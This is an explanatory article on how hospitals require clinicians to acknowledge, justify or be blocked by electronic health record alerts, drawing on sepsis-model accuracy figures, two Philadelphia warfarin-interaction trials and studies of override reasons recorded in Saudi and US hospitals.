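# Requiring clinicians to acknowledge or justify dismissing hospital alerts, and what follows

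## What it means to require a response to an alert

Hospitals' electronic health records usually include decision support, software that compares a patient's data with medical knowledge and advises the clinician. This advice mainly takes the form of alerts, which are messages that appear when a rule or a statistical model flags a patient or an order. Clinicians can ignore some alerts, but others block work on screen until someone responds. The hospital decides whether a click is enough or the response must include a reason, a typed explanation or a colleague's agreement.

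The practice developed around drug orders, where alerts warn of allergies, interactions and wrong doses. It now extends to alerts from machine-learning models, such as those for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Requiring a response to an alert costs a hospital very little, but it takes clinicians' time and attention. Whether it helps patients is an empirical question.

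### From the order to the log

A doctor might order the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient who already takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Together the two can cause muscle breakdown and kidney injury. When the doctor tries to sign the order, the record system finds the pair in a table of known interactions and opens a window. *Reducing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) describes a typical version, in which the prescriber could not continue without responding. Several warnings about one drug appeared together in the same font and color, and a button marked "Override" dismissed them all.

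An interruptive alert halts the clinician's work. The clinician can accept the alert by changing or cancelling the order, or override it by dismissing it or going ahead despite it. Some systems then ask for an override reason, either from a list or as free text. An acknowledgement is weaker than acceptance because it records that the clinician has seen the alert but doesn't imply agreement.

The system logs the clinician's response. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), guidance from the US federal office that runs the certification of record systems, lists the minimum feedback data that a certified system must make available for export: the alert, the action taken, the user, any comment they left, the date and the location. The list doesn't include whether the doctor was right or what happened to the patient, so anyone who wants to know has to read the patients' charts.

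### How much a hospital can demand

| Demand | What the clinician has to do | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing; a flag or icon sits in the chart | That the notice appeared |
| One-click pop-up | Close the window | That someone closed it |
| Coded reason | Pick a reason from a list | The choice, accurate or not |
| Typed justification | Write an explanation | Whatever the clinician typed |
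| Second person's approval | Consult a pharmacist or specialist | Who agreed |
| Block | Abandon the order or find another route | An order that never went through |

Pop-ups, coded reasons and typed justifications are all soft stops, because the clinician can override the alert without anyone else's approval. Approval by a second person and outright blocks are hard stops. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* makes roughly the same distinction, but usage varies. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on. A claim that hard stops work or do harm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the alert required of the clinician.

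Most hospitals use the options near the top of the table. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of interaction alerts, about 3.1 million, from ten US sites. Clinicians overrode 91% of them. Two sites required a reason for every override. At the other eight, a reason was optional, and clinicians gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides. Wright and colleagues also note that hard stops are rare, even for severe interactions. There is some evidence for interrupting clinicians. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomized trials only for interruptive alerts. The studies of passive alerts all had positive results, but none of them was a randomized trial.

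Hospitals can also require a response through policy, without changing the software's settings. A hospital can instruct nurses to assess flagged patients at the bedside, or tell a team to review each case and document its findings. A mandated review is a policy that staff assess every flagged patient and document the assessment, whatever the software allows. Under such a policy, a doctor who closes the pop-up immediately may still have to visit the patient. These policies can also limit clinicians' discretion. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, which concerns a score for spotting deteriorating patients, one doctor and two nurses felt that nurses had too little leeway in responding to the score, and that many unnecessary actions followed.

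### Alerts from rules and alerts from models

The clarithromycin alert came from a rule that shows a warning when the chart contains two particular drugs. Hospitals also use rules for sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed community hospital whose old sepsis pop-up appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response, such as a fast pulse or a fever, plus one criterion for organ dysfunction. A doctor who disagrees with an alert like that knows which criterion to dispute. For example, the patient's pulse may be fast because of pain, or their blood pressure may always be low.

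That hospital later replaced the rule with a machine-learning system, a kind of decision support that ONC defines by its use of "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data". One widespread example is the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, from the record-system vendor Epic. It uses 66 features of a patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score crosses a threshold that each health system chooses.

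The same score on this scale can mean different things in different hospitals, and a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model in four US health systems after each had tuned it on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

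A doctor who disagrees with the model therefore has fewer specific points to dispute than one who disagrees with a drug rule. The screen may list the inputs that raised the score, but explaining one away does not show whether the score would still have crossed the threshold. Reasons written for drug rules, such as "patient tolerated before", have no obvious counterpart. The doctor can still cite general disagreement or facts the model did not take into account. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians gave these kinds of reasons for dismissing Epic's alert: it conflicted with their own assessment, a sepsis evaluation was already under way, or they were not on the patient's primary team.

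The difference between rules and scores is one of degree, since a rule with dozens of conditions is no easier to dispute than a score. Still, hospital staff seem to notice the difference. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* summarizes a study by Joshi and colleagues of 15 US medical centers, where hospital leaders described more distrust and confusion around machine-learning sepsis tools than around rule-based ones.

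### Why a high override rate can be correct

Take 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that a model flags; at 80%, it flags 16 of the 20. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it leaves alone; at 90%, it leaves alone 882 of the other 980 and flags 98. Clinicians therefore receive 114 alerts, and the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is

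16 / (16 + 98) = 14%.

The remaining 86% are false, and a clinician judging only whether the patient has sepsis should dismiss them. The share is this high mainly because sepsis is rare. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same model would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 47%.

These numbers are realistic. Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, without showing clinicians its output. With one score per hospitalization and a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers evaluated the scores repeatedly during each stay, which is closer to what a clinician would experience, the positive predictive value fell to 4%,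 or 24 false alerts for every true one. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the positive predictive value per hospital stay was between 13% and 26%.

The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, and a manager can't tell from it alone whether they are dismissing the right ones. In the worked example, clinicians who judged every case perfectly would have an override rate of 86%. Clinicians who dismissed 86% of alerts at random, without reading any, would have the same rate but would dismiss the alerts for about 14 of the 16 flagged patients with sepsis. If a hospital lowered the rate to 50%, its clinicians would accept 57 alerts, of which at most 16 would be true.

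Much also depends on what a clinician must do after accepting an alert. In the example, a flagged patient has a 14% chance of sepsis, compared with 2% for patients in general. A quick bedside check may be sensible at those odds, but starting antibiotics on all 114 flagged patients would not be. Wong and colleagues suggest bedside screening by nurses or team huddles to sort the flagged patients. A correct alert can still be useless if the team is already treating the infection.

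Hospital staff who manage alerts have come to expect low acceptance rates. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed people at a large Boston hospital, where an information-systems employee considered an alert really good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

### Judging the overrides themselves

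An override is appropriate if expert reviewers who examine the case judge it clinically correct. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) brought together 23 studies of alerts shown when clinicians place orders. Across these studies, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

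The share that was appropriate varied widely by type of alert. In individual studies, it ranged from 83% to 100% for drug allergy alerts, 12% to 87.5% for kidney function alerts, and 0% to 84% for drug interaction alerts. The review's abstract gives somewhat different ranges from its study-by-study figures. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also concluded that appropriateness depends largely on the type of alert.

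A range of 0% to 84% for one type of alert suggests that the studies differed in their criteria as well as in the prescribing they reviewed. Each research team drew up its own criteria from guidelines and clinical experience. Reviewers within a team agreed closely, but two teams might not have agreed with each other. The criteria were also sometimes generous. "Will monitor" often counted as an acceptable reason, though Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed that the monitoring took place.

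Overrides can still be harmful. One study in the review, by Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides among intensive-care patients, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The comparison is observational, and sicker patients may account for part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that reviewers' judgments of appropriateness reflected a real difference in risk, which the raw override rate would have missed.

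### Alert fatigue

The standard explanation for bad overrides is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts after getting many that were irrelevant or false. This could happen through at least two mechanisms, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Under cognitive overload, clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort and miss the useful ones. Under desensitization, they respond less to an alert as it becomes familiar, even if they get few others. A hospital should cut uninformative alerts if it thinks the problem is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it thinks the problem is desensitization.

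The researchers used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time. This pattern fits overload better than desensitization, but acceptance is a poor measure of attention because clinicians who receive more alerts may also receive worse ones and be right to reject more of them.

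For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognized an alert from its title and cancelled it at once, and many of these did not feel fatigued. Some doctors found a few of the alerts they quickly dismissed useful because they had prompted a moment's thought. A quick dismissal is therefore weak evidence that the doctor wasn't paying attention.

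### What hospitals hope for, and what may go wrong

Wright and colleagues found little published on why clinicians should have to respond to an alert, but the reasons they list fall into three groups. First, a prescriber who has to justify an override may reconsider it. Second, the response creates accountability by documenting that the prescriber knew of the risk. That record may matter in a malpractice case, and inside a hospital it can spare the pharmacist a phone call. Third, a log of what clinicians override, and why, could show which alerts to fix or switch off.

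Staff who oversee alerts told Khan and Schnipper that hospitals' motives can also include fear of missing a case, fear of a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and distrust of clinicians. A team met monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less, but the hospital retired only zero to two a month out of thousands, which suggests that collecting data on alerts is easier than acting on it.

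Against these hopes stand three suspected costs. Time is the plainest: each answer takes seconds, but a large hospital generates a great many alerts.

Some clinicians answer reflexively. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians filled a mandatory text box with a space or random characters. In their own data, clinicians answered drug interaction alerts with unrelated reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", because many sites used one list of reasons for every kind of drug alert. One of the doctors in the Australian interviews had never learned how to respond correctly and said, "So you just choose something that makes sense." If such answers are common, the lawyer and the engineer who later rely on the log will draw wrong conclusions from it.

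Requiring a response could also push clinicians to accept alerts they should dismiss, if accepting takes one click and dismissing takes a typed paragraph. In the worked example, some of the 98 flagged patients who do not have sepsis might get blood tests and antibiotics because a tired doctor wanted to clear the screen. A hard stop makes disagreeing take even more effort and can delay treatment that a patient needs.

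All six are hypotheses, and acceptance rates alone cannot test them, because extra attention and extra pressure would both raise those rates. If requiring a response improves attention, clinicians should override fewer true alerts without accepting more false ones. If it serves accountability, the recorded reasons should match the charts. If it serves repair, the hospital should be able to name alerts it changed because of the responses.

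## Two Philadelphia trials of drug-interaction alerts

In August 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began two randomized trials, a week apart, to test whether prescribers reconsider an order when they have to respond to an alert. Both trials took place in the same health system with the same kinds of prescribers. The alerts warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, with a second drug that makes bleeding more likely. One trial's alert required prescribers to give a reason for going ahead, while the other's blocked the order.

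### Asking for a reason

Doctors try not to combine warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can irritate the stomach and weaken clotting. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about this combination. The control group got the passive warning that came with the hospitals' commercial ordering software, and the other group got a customized alert that required a response. The hypothesis, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, was that having to pause and enter a specific reason for the override would make prescribers significantly less likely to combine the drugs.

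Clinicians did not respond better to the customized alert. The trial ran for more than 16 months, and the desired response was not reordering the drug that had triggered the alert. Clinicians gave this response to 114 of 464 customized alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive alerts in the control group (28%). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Applied to the control group's 28%, that interval implies a desired-response rate between roughly 15% and 35% with the customized alert. The results are therefore compatible with a modest improvement or a modest worsening, but a large improvement is unlikely.

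The trial compared one alert with another, so the result doesn't show that warnings are useless. The customized alert also had a new format, so the trial can't separate the effect of the format from that of requiring a reason.

A harder problem is that the researchers counted every reorder as inappropriate. If many were justified, extra thought by clinicians might have barely changed the rate. The recorded reasons could help distinguish justified reorders from careless ones, but only if they were accurate. Whether such reasons are accurate is the question in the Saudi hospitals discussed next.

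### Blocking the order

The second trial concerned the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic often sold as Bactrim. The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so a previously safe dose of warfarin can become too strong. Brian Strom, the lead author of both trials, called this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions known to matter, according to a press release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

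Pharmacists in the system already called prescribers who ordered the two drugs together. Even so, 166 inpatients received both in the 2003–2004 fiscal year, according to CCEB's *Optimizing Use of Drugs*, a set of slides on the health system's drug-safety program. One premise of the study, also given in the slides, is that few infections respond to only one antibiotic. If that is right, a doctor who can't order the antibiotic in this pair can usually order another.

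HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the block worked. It applied when a resident physician or nurse practitioner ordered the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, ordered warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic, or ordered both at once. A pop-up window told the prescriber that the system could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction. The prescriber then had two ways to proceed:

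- enter in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weakened immune systems;
- leave the ordering software and telephone the pharmacist.

The researchers called this deliberate inconvenience a "nearly hard stop". For most patients it was a hard stop, because only the pharmacist could lift it.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 1,981 clinicians to the block and the rest to the usual arrangement, in which the order went through and a pharmacist called to object. The final analysis covered 1,971 of the clinicians, nearly all resident physicians. During the trial they wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs. These triggered 437 alerts, and the researchers analyzed 342 of them as separate events.

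This time the desired response was not reordering the triggering drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). The adjusted odds ratio for reordering was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045 to 0.33. Even the upper limit corresponds to a reduction of about two-thirds in the odds of reordering.

The university's ethics board had expected a result like this and had objected to the trial for that reason. It worried that patients in the control group would come to harm without the block, even though they were getting the hospitals' normal care. As a compromise, a monitoring board reviewed every episode in which the system triggered an alert. The monitoring board stopped the trial about three weeks early, on February 13, 2007, because of treatment delays in the blocked group.

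### How the delays arose

The block delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. A physician's blog post about the trial, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), describes the cases (CPOE, or computerized physician order entry, is the software in which doctors write orders). One patient got the antibiotic three days late, although the hospital's infectious-disease specialists had recommended it, and another never got it. The other two had warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days.

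Strom's explanation, in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, was that the prescribers had probably become distracted partway through the order and never called the pharmacist. On a busy ward, a resident can easily see the pop-up, intend to call, then answer a page about another patient and forget.

The lapse was dangerous because, if a prescriber in the blocked group never called the pharmacist, the patient went without a drug that someone had decided they needed. In the control group, the pharmacist had to make the call, and the patient received both drugs if that didn't happen. The block's weakness exists wherever a second person has to agree before work can continue, including hospitals where a nurse needs a physician's approval to override an alert.

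The exception built into the pop-up left out the patients more likely to be harmed by a delay. Prescribers could lift the block themselves if the antibiotic was meant to prevent one kind of pneumonia, a use in which a day's wait usually matters little. They had to phone if they were treating an existing infection, even though a day's wait can then matter a great deal.

The researchers had foreseen both kinds of delay. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced by MedPath, lists accidental interruption of warfarin and delay of the antibiotic in patients who needed it as secondary outcomes. The monitoring board found the four cases because it was reviewing each alert. A hospital that had installed the block and tracked only its override rate would have seen a large improvement and might have missed these cases.

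Strom thought that a less complicated process might reduce the risk. The software could hold the blocked order in a queue and notify the pharmacist automatically, so that a forgotten order stays on someone's list. The Philadelphia trial did not test this, and the health system abandoned the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US government's patient-safety site. When the results came out in 2010, the hospitals were again relying on calls from pharmacists.

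### Eighty-five changed orders and four delays

If clinicians in the blocked group had responded as the control group did, they would have left the drug off after about 26 of their 194 alerts (13.5% of 194). They actually did so after 111. The block therefore produced about

111 − 26 = 85

extra desired responses, along with four delays. That is roughly 21 changed orders for each delay, and one delay for every 48 or 49 alerts.

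This comparison assumes that each of the 85 changed orders spared a patient some average risk of bleeding, and that each delay exposed a patient to some average risk from going untreated. If so, the block does more good than harm unless a delay is at least 21 times as dangerous as taking the two drugs together.

In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that the antibiotic delays were especially worrying because the drug is the single best treatment for some serious infections, International Business Times reports. Bates judged that waiting was riskier than the interaction for those patients. That alone doesn't show that the block did more harm than good, because the block would still come out ahead if a delay were five times as dangerous as the combination. But the danger of the combination in a hospital may be small. The physician's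 blog points out that doctors may prescribe the two drugs together if they check the patient's clotting often, which is easy when the patient is already in the hospital. In that case, most of the 85 changed orders prevented little harm, and it is not hard for a delay to be 21 times as dangerous as the combination, the ratio at which the block would do net harm.

The rate of delays is also uncertain, because four delays in 194 alerts are statistically compatible with a true rate of about one to ten per 194 alerts.

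Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine said in its release that none of the four patients came to harm. Strom told the *Wall Street Journal* that the block "actually hurt people", a remark repeated in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. The slides describe "potential patient harm" from delayed access to "life-sustaining therapy". The trial did not evaluate patients' outcomes, so it can't show whether the delays harmed anyone or whether the block prevented any bleeds.

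Philadelphia was a favorable setting for a block in one respect, because the rule reliably detected whether a patient had orders for both drugs. An alert from a model that is often wrong, like the sepsis scores described earlier, would have a worse balance of benefit and harm, because its false alerts could lead to forgotten telephone calls without preventing any harm.

### Why a drug left off is not a patient protected

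The figure of 85 depends on treating "not reordered within 10 minutes" as a good result. By that measure, an alert succeeds even if it stops an order for a necessary antibiotic and the doctor doesn't remember it until three days later, or the patient never receives it. The researchers needed the monitoring board's case reviews because their main outcome did not distinguish between preventing a dangerous prescription and losing a necessary one.

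The measure also doesn't account for what the doctor prescribes instead. Giving up on trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole counts as the desired response whether the doctor switches to an equally good antibiotic that doesn't interact with warfarin, as the researchers hoped, or to one that is weaker or has side effects of its own.

Most of the orders that clinicians persisted with were for warfarin, which raises the same issue. In the blocked group, clinicians reordered the triggering drug within 10 minutes after 83 alerts, and HealthExec reports that the drug was warfarin in 78 of those cases. In the control group, it was warfarin in 121 of 128. Doctors prescribe warfarin for patients with clots in their leg veins, an irregular heartbeat or an artificial heart valve, and some of these patients are in danger if they miss doses. A doctor who insists on warfarin for a patient with an artificial valve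 may be right, perhaps with a lower dose and an extra blood test, but the trial counted that as an undesired response.

The ten-minute limit probably also exaggerated the block's advantage. A pharmacist has to notice the combination, find the prescriber and make the case. If the doctor agreed half an hour later and cancelled the order, the patient was as safe as if the block had worked, but a ten-minute count would miss it. This may be why the control group's rate was 13.5%, half the 28% that a passive on-screen message achieved in the first trial. A telephone call from a colleague seems unlikely to be that much less persuasive than a message box, though the drugs were different and doctors may have been more reluctant to cancel their warfarin orders.

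Another limitation is that the trial randomized clinicians instead of patients. Residents share patients, so a resident who was blocked could have asked a colleague in the control group to enter the order. Any such cases would have made the block look more effective than it was.

A difference of 44 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain easily, and the block clearly changed what doctors ordered. It is unknown how much of that change was good for patients.

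The first trial compared a required reason with a passive message, and the second compared a block with a telephone call, so the two cannot be treated as a single experiment on how much an alert should demand of clinicians. Neither compared a block with a required reason, which is the choice a hospital designing an alert usually faces.

### Hard stops in other hospitals

Powers and colleagues (2018), at Yale University, looked for that comparison in a systematic review of 32 studies of hard stops. Their definitions of hard and soft stops are close to the ones used here, so the first Philadelphia alert would count as a soft stop. Some of the hard stops in the review were form fields that the user had to fill in before moving on, rather than pop-ups.

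TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 79% or 88% of the studies found improvement, depending on the kind of measure. Of 15 studies of how care was delivered, 11 found improvement in the measure they targeted, but only half of the studies of health outcomes did. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer drug hypersensitivity reactions.

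Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and the hard stops did better in three. The fourth tested alerts that reminded staff to renew orders for physical restraints. Both versions improved ordering compared with no alert, and they did not differ in the number of orders or the time to renewal.

Three of the four studies favored hard stops, which is thin evidence for preferring them, especially given the outcomes measured. Only one study compared the two designs on an outcome of care delivery, which was the money saved by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. Blocking a duplicate test is much less risky than blocking an antibiotic, because the patient already has the result and loses little if the doctor gives up. None of the studies compared rates of adverse events, so there is no comparison of the two designs on the harm that ended the Philadelphia trial.

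The review also found that users worked around hard stops. Ten studies reported on users' experience, and in three of them users accepted the hard stop poorly:

- One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Documentation did not increase, and users said they avoided the template because of the hard stops.
- In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert.
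- In a third, clinicians had to complete a pain assessment. Many took the fastest route through it, even when this produced inaccurate and contradictory records.

The second and third of these leave false information in the chart, where other clinicians may rely on it. The Philadelphia block created a similar temptation because typing one approved indication was quicker than calling the pharmacy.

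Users accepted hard stops more readily in hospitals that had involved them in the design, revised the alert several times and responded quickly to complaints. In one study, the researchers thought users had accepted the hard stop because it rarely appeared. That fits the overload explanation of alert fatigue and suggests that hard stops may not work as well for fifty drug pairs as for one.

A newer review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covers research up to 2023 but groups hard and soft stops together as interruptive alerts instead of comparing them. Of 12 randomized trials of such alerts, 8 found better prescribing. Results for drug-interaction alerts were less consistent, with improvement in 5 of 10 studies of any design. One of the five was the Philadelphia block. The review counts it as a success for prescribing and says its unintended consequences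 did not harm patients, a more lenient judgment than that of the monitoring board, which stopped the trial.

The quality of this research is also poor. Only 2 of the 13 randomized trials in the review concealed the allocation, which keeps whoever enrolls participants from influencing which group they join. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and 7 of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care.

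Based on the second trial, Strom recommended that hospitals use hard stops very sparingly, only where there is no alternative, such as when a doctor orders isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Unlike the hard stop in the Philadelphia trial, this one would rarely block a correct order, because almost no pregnant patient has a good reason to take the drug. It would also do little harm if the doctor forgot to call the pharmacist, since the patient's acne would only go untreated for a few more days.

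## Override reasons recorded in two Saudi hospitals

King Saud University Medical City in Riyadh has two teaching hospitals, one with 850 inpatient beds and the other with 250. Both moved from handwritten to electronic orders in May 2015. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers the system's alert reports from June 2015 to December 2017. During that time, physicians ordered about 5.1 million medications, received 4.4 million alerts and overrode 95.2% of those alerts.

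Every alert was a soft stop. A physician who overrode one had, in principle, to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and could then type an explanation. The hospitals therefore collected more than four million reasons for overrides.

### What the physicians recorded

| Entry | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician Approved Override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No Overridden Reason Selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
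| Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician Clinical Judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician Addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Six other menu options and free text | 115,705 | 2.7% |

The hospitals required physicians to give a reason for overriding an alert, but the system did not enforce this. The menu included "No Overridden Reason Selected", and orders with that entry still went through. The entry reads like a default that software fills in when nobody has picked a reason, but it isn't clear whether physicians chose it or skipped the menu.

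The most common entry, "Physician Approved Override", is hardly better, because the log already shows that a physician overrode the alert. Together these two entries account for 81% of the overrides. Apart from "Other", the remaining options all name who reviewed, approved or judged something, and none states a fact about the patient. A physician who knew that a patient had taken the same two drugs together for years had no option for recording that.

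Physicians typed something for about 13,500 overrides, but 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The remaining entries, roughly 4,400, were readable explanations, or one for every thousand overrides overall. (The study's two subtotals add up to 73 more than its total.) Some were informative, such as one explaining that a patient was struggling with refills due on different dates and had therefore received all the prescriptions that day. Others, such as "allowed by doctor", suggest that the person typing was not always the one who had made the decision.

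The published counts also show that some recorded reasons did not match their alerts. Physicians chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of these entries must belong to alerts about something else, such as a duplicate drug. The true number is probably much higher, because physicians presumably answered many interaction alerts with one of the two most common entries.

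An override could be appropriate even if the reason for it was poorly recorded. Two clinical pharmacists compared 307 overrides with the patients' charts and judged 244 of them (79%) appropriate. This isn't a hospital-wide rate, because the sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, while 80% of all alerts concerned duplicate drugs. Many of those were a nuisance. For example, a physician who prescribed 9 mg of warfarin using several tablet strengths could trigger several duplicate alerts with one prescription. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per medication, which probably explains why so few physicians typed an explanation.

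Overrides of allergy alerts were more worrying. The pharmacists judged only 23 of 37 sampled overrides appropriate for one type of allergy alert and 16 of 37 for another, called "new drug allergy". The hospitals could not have used the recorded reasons to find the dangerous cases, because a physician could enter the same reason for dismissing a pointless duplicate warning as for dismissing a warning about a real allergy.

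Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason" option and tailoring the menu to each type of alert. Removing the option without tailoring the menu would fill the gap in the log, but many physicians would probably switch to "Physician Approved Override". Tailoring the menu seems more promising because it would at least let physicians record a clinical reason.

### Checking the reasons against the charts

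The reasons recorded at another Saudi hospital, in Medina, look much more useful. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians there overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). A colleague could act on either statement, but both describe only what the physician intends to do, so someone has to check the chart to find out whether it was done.

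In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues examined alert overrides at 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The health system had already removed many irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained. To override an alert about a serious interaction, they had to select one of five coded reasons. The researchers randomly sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, 496 in total.

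"Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason, given for 218 overrides (44%). Clinicians chose "other" 98 times and left the box for details empty in 80 of those cases.

An expert panel judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart problems or serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin). A pharmacist then checked whether the patients' charts supported the recorded reasons for the other 338.

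| Recorded reason | Overrides checked | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with nothing typed | 80 | 70 (88%) |

To check whether monitoring had followed, the pharmacist looked for an order for the relevant test within a set period, such as three weeks for the clotting test that warfarin requires and twelve weeks for a marker of muscle damage. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where clinicians had said they would monitor the patient, the pharmacist found no such order. Some patients may have had the test elsewhere, and some doctors may have decided later that it wasn't needed. The sample came from the clinicians who overrode the most alerts, so others may have kept more of their promises.

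Of the override reasons, "other" with nothing typed had the most support in the charts. The notes usually contained a possible explanation, most often that the patient had already received both drugs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because any plausible explanation counted as support for "other", while monitoring required a specific test. But it suggests that clinicians who type nothing often do have a reason, and that choosing an acceptable-sounding reason from a menu is weak evidence that the clinician acted on it.

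The recorded reasons also affected the panel's verdicts. The researchers selected overrides for chart review if the clinician had chosen "other", prior tolerance or the lack of an alternative, and, judging by the numbers, all of these counted among the 338 "appropriate" ones. The 68% rate of appropriate overrides therefore depends partly on accepting the clinician's stated reason. Only 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) both passed the initial screening and had support in the chart.

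Clinicians can also justify an override by saying the alert is wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) covers six intensive-care units at a US hospital where explaining an override was optional. Clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked the 93 of these that involved allergies, doses or interactions, and agreed with the override in 40 of 48 allergy cases, 21 of 30 dose cases and none of the 15 interaction cases.

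The zero partly reflects the reviewers' strict standard. They counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the combination carried any risk, however rare, so almost no interaction alert could qualify as inaccurate. The doctors may have meant that the risk was acceptable for a patient under constant observation. For allergies and doses, the label was a useful guide to bad alerts. The resident who used it most chose it for only 39% of overrides, which suggests that people selected it deliberately rather than clicking the nearest option.

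### How empty and false entries arise

At six US veterans' medical centers in 2003 and 2004, prescribers had to type a reason whenever they overrode a critical drug interaction alert. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, found no reason for 53% of these overrides. They suspected that the software accepted a press of the space bar or enter key as an answer. Pharmacists on the research team rated only 20% of the critical overrides as having a useful reason, meaning one that showed the prescriber knew of the interaction and had done something about it.

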